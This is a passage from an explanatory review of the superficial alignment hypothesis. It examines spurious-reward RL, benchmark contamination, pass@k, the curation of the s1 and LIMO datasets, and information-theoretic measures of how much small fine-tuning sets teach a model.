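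Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model. It is less obvious why they should change the model in any consistent direction. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a bias in the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem. An answer with an above-average reward gets a positive advantage, A, and one with a below-average reward gets a negative one. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, training then tries to increase

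min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

for each token, where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r within the stated limits. Once r goes above 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer pushes it higher, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. Below 1 − ε, the reverse happens.

Without clipping, the pushes up and down from random rewards would cancel on average. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 90%. Clipping would help push the probability down only above 108%, which it can never reach, but helps push it back up below 72%. A token that started at 10% has no such advantage, because clipping helps push it down above 12% and up below 8%. Overall, clipping strengthens whatever the model was already likely to do.

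Even before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math models often wrote solutions in the style of a Python program, without running any code. Solutions in this style are more often correct in these models, and random rewards made them more common. On this account, training made the models use one of their better methods more often, rather than teaching them a new one.

Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models very little or made them worse, as one would expect if the method depends on a useful habit that only some models have. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two types of logic puzzle but not on the others tested, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

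In an online critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few examples. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500. That gain of 24.4 points required no training and is larger than the gain from random rewards. The two results come from different teams' tests, but the comparison makes it more likely that much of what random rewards brought out was easy to elicit.

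### Was the skill just a memory of the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) objects that the improvement from random rewards may have come from answers the model had memorized, not from better reasoning. MATH500 is older than Qwen2.5, so its problems could have been in the pretraining text. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. If Qwen had memorized these problems, it had probably seen their answers too.

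On newly generated problems, which cannot have leaked into Qwen's training data, only correct rewards gave the model a stable improvement. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. That result is weaker evidence because the contest is much harder than MATH500, and the difficulty could have contributed to the drop.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better reasoning would produce the same change, so this criterion assumes part of what the paper needs to show.

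*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation. It argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed training data, and that random rewards mainly make the model's choices less varied. The argument is reasonable for the training problems, but leaked test problems would be enough to inflate the scores. *Checking the Checkers* also describes research that found gains in models other than Qwen and judged the clipping bias too small to explain them. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

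If the contamination explanation is right, random rewards brought out something already in the model, but part of it was memory of the benchmark. The control can show that an improvement came from what the model had already learned without showing that it reflects a general skill.

### What can the untouched model do in many attempts?

One can also look for latent ability without any training, by letting the original model try each problem many times. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, then

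pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Comparing pass@k before and after training helps to separate new ability from greater consistency.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Training improves performance when a model has a few attempts at each problem, but it often shrinks the range of problems the model can solve with many attempts. The paper also reports that the base model could already generate the solutions produced after training. It concludes that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning methods can achieve. If so, the skill was latent in the base model in a fairly strong sense.

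A high pass@k can also reflect guessing. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. With 128 guesses, the chance is only 12% if they are random, but 92% if the model can narrow the answer down to 50 equally plausible numbers. Guessing favours the base model when *k* is large, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. A base model could therefore overtake its trained version without being better at reasoning.

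Programming is less open to this objection, since a random program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests. In mathematics, researchers can read the working behind the correct answers. The finding that the base model could generate the trained model's solutions is also better evidence than pass@k alone, because it covers the reasoning as well as the final number. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the result depends on how probable a solution must be to count as one the model could already produce.

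Another objection is that the training runs may have been too short. Early training may mostly make a model more consistent, and the model may only later find solutions that the base model would almost never produce. In one of Wang and colleagues' single-problem experiments, average scores rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after the model had mastered its training problem. They did not test whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts, so the result shows that short runs can understate the gains, but not that long runs create new abilities.

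*Reasoning or Memorization?* has more direct evidence. After training with correct rewards on the paper's newly generated problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than before, even when the best of 16 attempts counted. Greater consistency alone doesn't easily explain this, although 16 attempts would miss a very rare ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version can do, in this case with a curriculum of training problems.

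*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that the limit does not apply to distillation, which matters more for s1 and LIMO because both learned from another model's traces. Distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning from the teacher and widen the range of problems a model can solve. The result from Hochlehnert and colleagues fits this, because the small s1.1 model's lead over its starting model grew when both had ten attempts.

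Li and colleagues found signs that the models already had part of the ability before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several models on 17,000 of R1's traces and gave the original versions up to 128 attempts at each problem in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. One attempt after fine-tuning was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts before it. Models that did badly even with several attempts, such as Llama-3.1 8B, also gained little from the traces. But the two versions of a model could get similar overall scores without solving the same problems. The stronger models probably already had some of the ability, and the traces may have taught them the rest.

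## How much do curation and difficulty contribute?

The 800 traces in LIMO and 1,000 in s1 were what remained after a long selection process. If almost any thousand traces would have worked as well, the examples probably contributed little. If only carefully chosen traces work, they may contain something the model lacked, and the small size of the dataset is weaker evidence of what the model could already do.

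### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

Muennighoff and colleagues collected questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included old contest papers, crossword puzzles, law school admission tests and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics. Gemini wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question, and the researchers then narrowed the pool:

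| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 59,029 |
| After removing questions on which the call to Gemini failed | 54,116 |
| After removing formatting faults, such as references to missing images | 51,581 |
| After removing questions that either of two Qwen models solved | 24,496 |
| After sampling by subject and trace length | 1,000 |

The two Qwen models had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Muennighoff and colleagues went on to train the larger one. They acknowledge that using this model in the filter may have tailored the filter to their own experiment.

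For the last step, Claude sorted the questions by subject. The researchers repeatedly picked a subject at random, each equally likely, and then a question within it. The question with the longest trace had a weight of one half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. This strongly favored long traces, so about seven times in eight the chosen question had one of the three longest traces left in its subject. Selecting by length also meant that Gemini had to write tens of thousands of traces before the researchers could choose 1,000.

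This procedure chose only 616 of the 1,000 questions. The other 384 came from sources the researchers already trusted: AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and problems from MATH, the collection behind MATH500, that it had answered correctly after more than 5,600 tokens of reasoning. None of the 384 appears in s1's three tests, but they come from the same three families of questions. They also made the mix of subjects less even. An even draw from 50 subjects would give each subject about 12 of the 616 questions, but the final set has 109 on geometry, 98 on number theory and 75 on combinatorics. So a fair amount of s1's training data resembled the test problems.

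The 384 also make the set's overall accuracy higher than that of the remaining solutions. The whole set has 536 correct solutions, and these 384 were correct by design, so only about 152 of the other 616, or one in four, can have been right. This figure is approximate because a newer version of Claude did the final grading. The selection favoured questions that were hard for Gemini as well as for Qwen.

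### From tens of millions of problems to 800

Ye and colleagues used a much harsher filter for the revised LIMO dataset. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded every one that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved within four attempts. They then ran DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model 32 times on each remaining problem and kept the 2,125 problems that it solved one, two or three times. Requiring at least one success probably removed many problems with wrong official answers, as well as some that were too hard for the model.

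Three reasoning models (R1, DeepSeek's distilled model and QwQ-32B) each wrote several solutions to these problems. All six researchers examined solutions together, listed what the good ones had in common, and turned the list into a score that a program can calculate. Length counts for 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might" for 25%, and connecting words such as "therefore" and "since" for 25%, with the word counts adjusted for length. The researchers kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, and the top 800 problem-solution pairs became the dataset.

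Despite all the inspection that came before it, the final rule only measures how often a solution uses words associated with checking, not whether the checks are any good. This probably does little harm when strong models wrote all the candidates, because they usually do check something after writing "let me check". But the words alone cannot make a trace useful, since Li and colleagues' shuffled traces contained plenty of them and did not help.

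For the original 817 examples, the researchers also considered solutions from human experts and from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they were going to train. They used rules and a language model's judgements to choose among the candidates.

Both teams ended up training on problems that their starting model tends to fail. The s1 team tested the starting model directly. The LIMO team tested a model of the same size and family with far more training in reasoning, so the starting model would presumably have failed even more often. Choosing such problems makes sense for a small dataset, because a solution to a problem the model can already solve may mostly repeat what it would have written anyway. But it also makes the dataset's small size weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because a thousand examples chosen this way may contain much more of what the model is missing than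 a thousand ordinary examples would.

### Does the selection matter for s1?

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection by fine-tuning the same model on sets of 1,000 examples chosen in simpler ways. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 50.0% after training on their selection and 36.7% after training on a random set. After training on a set spread evenly over subjects, regardless of difficulty, it scored 26.7%, the same as before fine-tuning.

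The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps are again imprecise. The model solved four fewer problems when trained on the random set instead of the selected one. Resampling the contest's problems gives an interval for that loss of about 3 to 27 points at its narrowest, and a wider one if each model solved problems that the other missed. The published intervals are a loss of 10 to 40 points for the varied set and of zero to almost 37 points for a set of the 1,000 longest traces. Selection probably helped, but two random sets of 1,000 could also differ by four problems, and the team reports only one such set.

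The larger tests show smaller differences:

| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| At random | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| For variety of subject | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| For the longest traces | 90.4% | 59.6% |
| For quality, difficulty and variety together | 93.0% | 57.6% |

On MATH500, random examples produced 6.6 of the 9 points gained with the full selection. The paper's conclusion that random selection is "much worse" on all three benchmarks therefore depends a good deal on the AIME. On GPQA, the longest traces did slightly better than the full selection, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

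The selected examples also tend to be longer than the random ones. Gemini's reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens across the whole pool, while the selected examples average about 4,700. The second figure may include the final answers, which would make the real gap smaller. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on more text, even though the number of examples is the same.

How the researchers processed the examples mattered at least as much as how they chose them. In one test they cut off every training example at 4,096 tokens, which removed the endings of 74% of them. The model then scored 30.0% on the AIME, compared with 50.0% after training on the complete examples, even though the questions, the teacher and the number of examples were the same. It also reasoned for three times as long, averaging almost 21,000 tokens per problem, apparently because it had seen too few examples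 that finished reasoning and gave an answer. Someone who had run only the shortened version would have concluded that these 1,000 examples barely improve performance on competition mathematics.

### Better traces and harder problems

While building the original LIMO dataset, Ye and colleagues tested the effects of solution quality and problem difficulty separately. To test quality, they sorted the available solutions to 500 problems into five levels. The best solutions were well organised, explained the important steps and included checks of the results. The worst were little more than lists of steps. Training on the best solutions rather than the worst raised scores by about 15 points on AIME and about 12 on MATH500.

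The 12-point difference on MATH500 is better evidence than anything in the s1 comparison, because the test has 500 problems and the training problems were the same at every quality level. But it doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because better solutions also tend to be longer, and models trained on them wrote longer answers. The solutions also came from both people and models. The researchers say they ignored the source when grading, but the best level may well have contained more of R1's solutions.

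"LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" tested the effect of difficulty by fine-tuning a model on each of three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions from R1. The easy set came from the two lowest levels of MATH, the middle set from the three higher levels, and the hard set from past AIME contests. The model trained on the hard set scored 51.5% on the 2024 AIME, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easy set.

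Practice on the same contest may have widened the hard set's lead on the AIME, since both the set and the test consist of AIME problems. But it cannot explain the whole benefit, because the hard set also gave the best result on MATH500, at 91.2%. The other two sets should have had the advantage on that test, since their problems came from MATH.

The easy problems also helped more than the comparison suggests. Training on five hundred of them produced a score of about 35%, which is 16 points below 51.5% but about 19 points above the starting model's 16.5% in the same team's tests. That gain is more than half of what the hard problems produced. R1's solutions to the easiest problems in MATH probably taught a strong model little new mathematics, but they could have shown it a way of working. This part of the gain therefore fits the superficial alignment hypothesis better than the part that depended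 on difficulty.

The hard set is also easier to build than LIMO's dataset, since it requires only 500 randomly chosen past AIME problems and R1's solutions to them. A model trained on it scores less than six points below the original LIMO on the AIME and 3.6 points below on MATH500, with 317 fewer examples. Most of LIMO's improvement over its starting model therefore did not require filtering millions of problems or having six researchers read solutions.

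Tests by Sun and colleagues support this. The model they trained on 1,000 of R1's traces did about as well on the 2024 AIME as s1.1 and LIMO, even though those traces had not gone through either team's pipeline.

### Choosing examples by length

Zhou and colleagues tested how the quality and diversity of chat data affect fine-tuning, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained on 2,000 examples at a time because training was less stable with 1,000. They attribute the half-point improvement from filtering Stack Exchange answers to quality. But the filter removed any answer under 1,200 characters as well as answers badly suited to an assistant, so some of the improvement could have come from length.

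To test diversity, Zhou and colleagues compared training on filtered Stack Exchange answers with training on wikiHow articles. Both are well written, but every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question. The Stack Exchange model received significantly better grades from ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two sites differ in more than the variety of their questions. But the result shows that longer training examples don't guarantee better grades, because the wikiHow articles are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers and the model trained on them still did worse.

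Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the "mental effort" of constructing such examples, which is difficult to scale up. But most of that effort may have been unnecessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from the 52,000 machine-written examples in Alpaca. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2 7B on these and another on the LIMA examples, then used GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers to 1,030 instructions. GPT-4 rated the Alpaca model's answer better 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3% of the time. The Alpaca model also came out ahead when PaLM 2, a Google model, was the judge.

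The two models wrote answers of similar length, so the known tendency of language model judges to favour long answers probably doesn't explain the result. Length helped to pick good examples within one collection, but that doesn't mean longer examples are always better, since the LIMA training examples are more than twice as long as the Alpaca ones.

GPT-3.5 graded the Alpaca data from 1 to 5 and gave most of the 1,000 longest examples a 3.5, below the 4.5 minimum used by AlpaGasus, an earlier selection method. But a model trained on the 1,000 longest examples beat one trained on the 1,000 highest-graded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses are harder to memorise, which forces a model to learn the style instead.

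For Llama-2 13B, however, LIMA's examples remained better than the long ones until GPT-3.5 rewrote the long responses to improve their structure and detail. Averaged over three base models, GPT-4 then preferred the Alpaca models in 59.9% of comparisons and the LIMA models in 20.2%. The study's human judges compared the long examples only with the full Alpaca set, preferring the long ones 71% of the time, so the evidence that they beat LIMA's comes from language models used as judges. The models trained on long examples did at least as well as the LIMA and AlpaGasus versions on benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning.

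If sorting a file with a program can replace weeks of careful writing, the particular content of the LIMA examples cannot have been essential. This supports the hypothesis for chat, where ratings from people and language models depend mostly on an answer's style.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning in *Z1* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on different parts of a collection of 107,000 programming traces. Three of the parts contained different examples but had the same total length, 74 million tokens. The scores are averages over MATH500, GPQA Diamond and a programming benchmark.

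| Training set | Examples | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| Random, small | 16,000 | 19 million | 48.5% |
| Shortest traces | 90,000 | 74 million | 49.1% |
| Random, large | 64,000 | 74 million | 50.1% |
| Longest traces | 33,000 | 74 million | 50.8% |
| All | 107,000 | 124 million | 53.1% |

The longest traces beat the larger random set by only 0.7 points, which is too little to mean much without repeated runs. On these figures, the total amount of text matters more than trace length, which Yu and colleagues emphasise. Adding 50 million tokens to the large random set improved the score by 3 points.

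Counting examples can be misleading. The longest traces look twice as efficient as random ones because 33,000 of them give the same result as 64,000 random traces, but the advantage almost disappears when the sets are measured in tokens. Selection may matter more in a set of only 1,000 examples, like s1's. The sets compared here are all far larger, and even a random set of 16,000 probably includes plenty of hard problems and long traces.

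### The teacher behind the traces

All of these reasoning datasets depend on another model that could already reason well. s1.1 differs from s1 only in using R1 instead of Gemini as the teacher. Besides the large gain on the 2025 AIME, scores rose from 92.6% to 94.4% on MATH500 and from 56.6% to 60.6% on GPQA. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and found it worse than R1, but published no scores.

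Another comparison suggests that the reasoning traces matter more than the questions. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 100,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection with ordinary worked solutions. The model's AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. They attribute the drop to uncurated reasoning. But the random set in the s1 experiment also took about half of its questions from NuminaMath without curating them. Training on 1,000 examples from that set, with Gemini's traces in place of ordinary solutions, improved the model on all three tests. The two experiments differ in size and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in outcomes is large.

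R1's reinforcement learning took millions of samples and several stages of training, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. The figures for s1's fine-tuning, 1,000 examples and seven hours of processor time, don't include that earlier training. LIMO also relied on a model trained on about 800,000 examples to filter its problems and write some of the candidate solutions.

The source of the student's skill depends on whether the traces contain something the student could not have produced, not on how expensive the teacher was to train. An expert can spend decades learning which advice to give, and the advice may still only remind a capable student to check her work. The change from Gemini's traces to R1's shows that the content of the traces matters, because the student, the questions and the number of examples stayed the same. It doesn't show whether R1 demonstrated methods that Qwen lacked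 or was better at bringing out methods Qwen already had.

One way to distinguish these would be to fine-tune the starting model on its own best attempts, selected for length and checking, with no stronger model involved. If it gained as much as it does from R1's traces, the stronger teacher would not have been necessary. If it gained much less, some of the skill probably came from R1. The candidate solutions for the original LIMO dataset included some from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the researchers did not report training on those alone.

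LIMA had no such teacher, and its training answers came from people. Three quarters of the examples came from websites where other people had already voted on the answers or moderated the articles. This also took a lot of human work that the number of examples doesn't reflect, but LIMA's results are easier to interpret because it could not have learned its reasoning from a stronger language model.

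### What makes a problem difficult?

A difficult example can differ from an easy one in at least three ways. It may have a longer solution, require unfamiliar methods, or lead the teacher to check its work more often. Researchers treat difficulty as a single quality, but these differences have different implications for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

If difficult examples help because they are long, the model is benefiting from more training text, and the count of 1,000 examples understates how much it received. Muennighoff and colleagues assume that harder problems need more reasoning, and use trace length as a measure of difficulty. This is reasonable on average, but a trace can also be long because the model can't find the right approach. When they resampled s1's answers until one was shorter than a set limit, accuracy was higher with shorter limits. Their explanation is that the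 model tends to produce a short attempt when it finds the right approach at once, while long attempts contain mistakes and backtracking. The same may be true of Gemini's traces, which would help explain why so few of the 616 sampled solutions were correct.

There is little evidence that difficult examples help by teaching the model unfamiliar methods. If they did, fine-tuning would supply at least part of the skill, and the improvement should be largest on problems that use the methods in the training set. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, training on a single branch of mathematics helped about equally whichever branch they chose, and LIMO's mathematical examples improved its answers to science questions. The large gain from easy problems is also evidence against this explanation. A few unfamiliar techniques could still explain some of the extra benefit of hard problems, particularly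 on the AIME, where past exams are a good guide to future questions.

The last possibility is that hard problems make the teacher check its results and abandon failing approaches, and that the student learns to do the same. Ye and colleagues give an example in which LIMO converts 24 minutes to 0.4 hours, questions the figure, and recalculates it. Given the same problem, the starting model fails to correct its own false statement and does not properly check its second equation. The ability to self-correct could already have been latent in the starting model, since pretraining text contains many examples of people correcting themselves, but we can't determine whether it was from one example of the model failing to do so.

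The experiment with five levels of trace quality comes closest to separating these explanations. Every level used the same problems, so the 12-point gain on MATH500 must have come from differences in the solutions, such as their length, organisation and amount of checking. A further experiment could keep the problems and the total number of tokens the same and vary only the checking, for instance by comparing solutions that verify each result with solutions that explain each step in more detail.

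## How much information does a small dataset carry?

Muennighoff and colleagues used several language models and tens of thousands of generated traces to choose the 1,000 examples for s1. Someone who already has the pool of 59,029 candidates needs only about 7,300 bits, or 913 bytes, to identify those examples. Someone without the pool needs the traces themselves, which take up a few hundred times as much space. The information in a dataset therefore depends on what the receiver already has, and for the superficial alignment hypothesis the receiver is the model before fine-tuning.

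### Naming the examples or writing them out

The first figure comes from counting. There are about 10^2,200 ways to choose 1,000 items from 59,029, so a message that picks out one of them needs

log₂(59,029 choose 1,000) ≈ 7,300 bits

or 7.3 bits per example. The size of the pool matters surprisingly little. The original 817 LIMO examples came from a much larger collection. If we assume it had 10 million problems, naming the 817 takes about 12,300 bits, and a pool ten times larger would add only 3.3 bits per example.

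These figures are upper limits, because a rule for selecting examples can be shorter than a list of the examples selected. Zhao and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from the 52,000 in the Alpaca dataset. Listing which examples they picked would take about 7,100 bits, but sorting by response length and keeping the longest 1,000 takes one line of code.

We can use surprisal to measure how many bits it takes to write out a trace. If a model gives a token the probability *p*, the token's surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 100% takes 0 bits, one with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. A compression method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to turn a text into a file almost exactly as long as the text's total surprisal, so a model that predicts the text better produces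 a shorter file.

Suppose that each of 1,000 traces has 4,000 tokens and that the average surprisal is half a bit, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 71% for the correct token. The whole set then takes

1,000 × 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000,000 bits

or 250 kB. The assumed length is fairly realistic, but the half bit is only a guess. Without any predictions, a code would have to give every token a number from the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that takes 17 bits per token, or 8.5 MB altogether. On these assumptions, the model's predictions save about 97% of the space.

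The 7,300 bits and the 2 million bits are two ways of describing the same dataset, so we shouldn't add them. Someone who has the pool can recover every trace from the short message, and someone who receives the traces in full has no use for the list. (They would add up if the receiver had all the questions but none of the traces. The list would then identify the questions, and the 2 million bits would supply the traces.)

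The longer description is the relevant one for what s1 could have learned, because Qwen started with its own parameters but not Gemini's traces. Supplying the whole pool first would take about 106 million bits at half a bit per token, over 50 times as many as writing out only the chosen traces.

The real datasets differ a good deal in length:

| Description | Tokens | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
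| List of 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,029 | | 7,300 | 0.9 kB |
| List of 817 examples from an assumed 10 million | | 12,300 | 1.5 kB |
| LIMA's training set, at 0.5 bits per token | 750,000 | 375,000 | 47 kB |
| s1's training set, at 0.5 bits per token | 4.7 million | 2.35 million | 294 kB |

The two training sets may differ by fewer bits than the table shows, because LIMA's examples are mostly human writing, which is probably harder to predict than a model's step-by-step working. At 2 bits per token, LIMA's set would take 1.5 million bits.

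The token totals also slightly overstate what each model received. Zhou and colleagues trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens, which must have shortened many of the wikiHow articles. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 to predict only the reasoning traces and solutions, not the questions. Repeated passes through the examples add no information, since the text is the same each time.

An example's length also depends on its subject. In s1's training set, geometry examples average about 5,100 tokens and computer science examples average 1,900.

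### Which of the bits can a model use?

A dataset can take many bits to describe and still be useless for training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains why with a story about two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model and use the same training procedure. Both have the questions in a dataset, but only Alice has the answers. She compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both train their copies on it, then Alice uses the updated model to compress the second answer, and so on. By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters. The number of bits she sent is the dataset's description length:

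MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the surprisal of answer yᵢ to question xᵢ for a model that has trained on all the earlier examples. To find how much of this was useful, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts what it would cost to send the same number of new answers with the finished model:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

L_test is the average surprisal of a new answer, and n is the number of examples. Suppose 1,000 traces cost 2 million bits during the first pass, and the fine-tuned model still needs 1,900 bits for each new trace. The excess description length is then 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kB. The other 1.9 million bits went on details of particular traces that don't help to predict new ones. (These figures are invented, since the paper's own examples are toy models.)

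The extreme case is a dataset whose answers are random, such as the results of 1,000 coin flips, which take 1,000 bits to send. A model can memorise them all, but encoding each new flip still takes one bit, so the excess description length is zero however long the training lasts.

A single answer can also carry a lot of information. Suppose a task could follow any of 1,024 rules, the model assigns them equal probability, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a "yes" would carry 10 bits and identify the rule. That is more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can carry on average, because "yes" was so unlikely.

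*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* suggests that a few examples can elicit a skill a model already has by showing it which kind of response somebody wants. For instance, a model could respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". A model that can already add may need only one example to learn which kind to give. The same example would be far less useful to a model that couldn't add.

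### A short password can take years to find

A random password of ten letters and digits contains about 60 bits of information. A computer making a billion guesses per second would take about 13 years on average to find it, but anyone who learns it can type it in a few seconds.

If researchers spend a year choosing 1,000 examples from a pool, the list of their choices is no longer than if they had picked at random. Testing many candidate datasets also adds little information. Choosing the one with the best test scores from 1,000 candidates adds at most 10 bits, and choosing from a million adds at most 20.

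Curation still matters. The 7,300 bits in the selection determine which 2 million bits of text the model trains on, and some traces are much more useful for training than others. If a well-chosen set works better than a random one, that is mostly because of what its examples contain, and the effort of finding them doesn't go into the model.

The effort required does affect who could find such a dataset. Training s1 took 7 hours of processor time, compared with 394 for training on the full pool, but someone starting from scratch would also have to collect the questions, generate the traces and work out how to choose among them. Once a team has published its examples, as the s1 team did, others can skip this work.

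*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* raises the safety concern that people with few resources could bring out a model's latent capabilities with little data and computation. A small dataset that does this is easy to copy but may be hard to find. So an evaluator who tries several small datasets and fails to elicit a dangerous skill can't conclude that no small dataset would elicit it.

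### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this idea of length to define the superficial alignment hypothesis more precisely. They first define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are problems, the outputs are written answers, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is the average it would get over problems drawn from the distribution.

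The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

For school mathematics at 90%, the shortest program is presumably very long, because it has to understand ordinary language, plan a solution and calculate. With access to a language model, it could be much shorter. If θ stands for the model's parameters and P_θ for a program that can use them, the conditional complexity is

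C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. It can't be much larger than the length of the model's description, because a program could always include the whole model.

These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Task complexity covers a distribution of problems and allows for mistakes, as machine learning requires.

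A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of δ. Under the restated hypothesis, a pretrained model is adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest with a relatively small b and a relatively high δ. A task is complex if no short program could do it without the model. Without this requirement, adding two numbers would count as support for the hypothesis, even though a short program can do it without the model.

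This version of the hypothesis no longer distinguishes between format and skill. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits in a line of code. If a model lacked only that method for some large class of problems, a very short program could supply it. The model would count as easily adaptable, even though it had gained a mathematical skill. A low conditional complexity therefore shows that the model lacked little information, but not that the missing information was about style.

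### Comparing prompts, data and adapters

Researchers have supported the hypothesis by showing that a model needs only a few examples, a small change to its parameters, or a good prompt. It isn't obvious how to compare 1,000 examples with a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each of them into a Python program and measure its length:

- A data program contains compressed training examples. It uses the model to decompress a batch, trains the model on it, then uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, much as Bob does.
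- An adapter program contains a small set of extra parameters that somebody has already trained. Beside a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the smallest adapter of the usual kind has 8,192 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 kB, compared with 34 MB for the matrix.
- A prompt program contains compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of each question.

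The program's length includes the script that runs everything, but not the work of producing the program's contents. An adapter program can be short even if training the adapter took hundreds of thousands of examples, because the program doesn't contain those examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs for three openly available models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and following instructions whose results a program can check (IFEval). They varied the number of training examples from 8 to 32,768, along with other settings, and kept a program only if no other was at least as short and scored at least as high. For Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

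Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of 151 kB, more than 270 times as long. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On IFEval, all three models reached their highest scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB.

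The script that runs the model makes up most of the length of the shortest programs. It takes 2,952 bits for an empty prompt and 3,704 for a prompt with examples. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, as the shortest programs often do, the compressed prompt is only about 650 bits, or some 80 characters of ordinary text. That is very strong evidence that Olmo3 32B already had most of what it needed for school mathematics, since 650 bits is far too little to teach arithmetic and problem solving.

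The 151 kB program is less striking, because a language model can compress text very well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that their full mathematics training set, an extended version of the GSM8K training set with 395,000 examples, compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. At that rate, 151 kB could hold about 16,000 examples, though the true number may be lower because early examples usually take more bits than later ones. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 traces like s1's take 2 million bits, about as many as 26,000 of these shorter examples.

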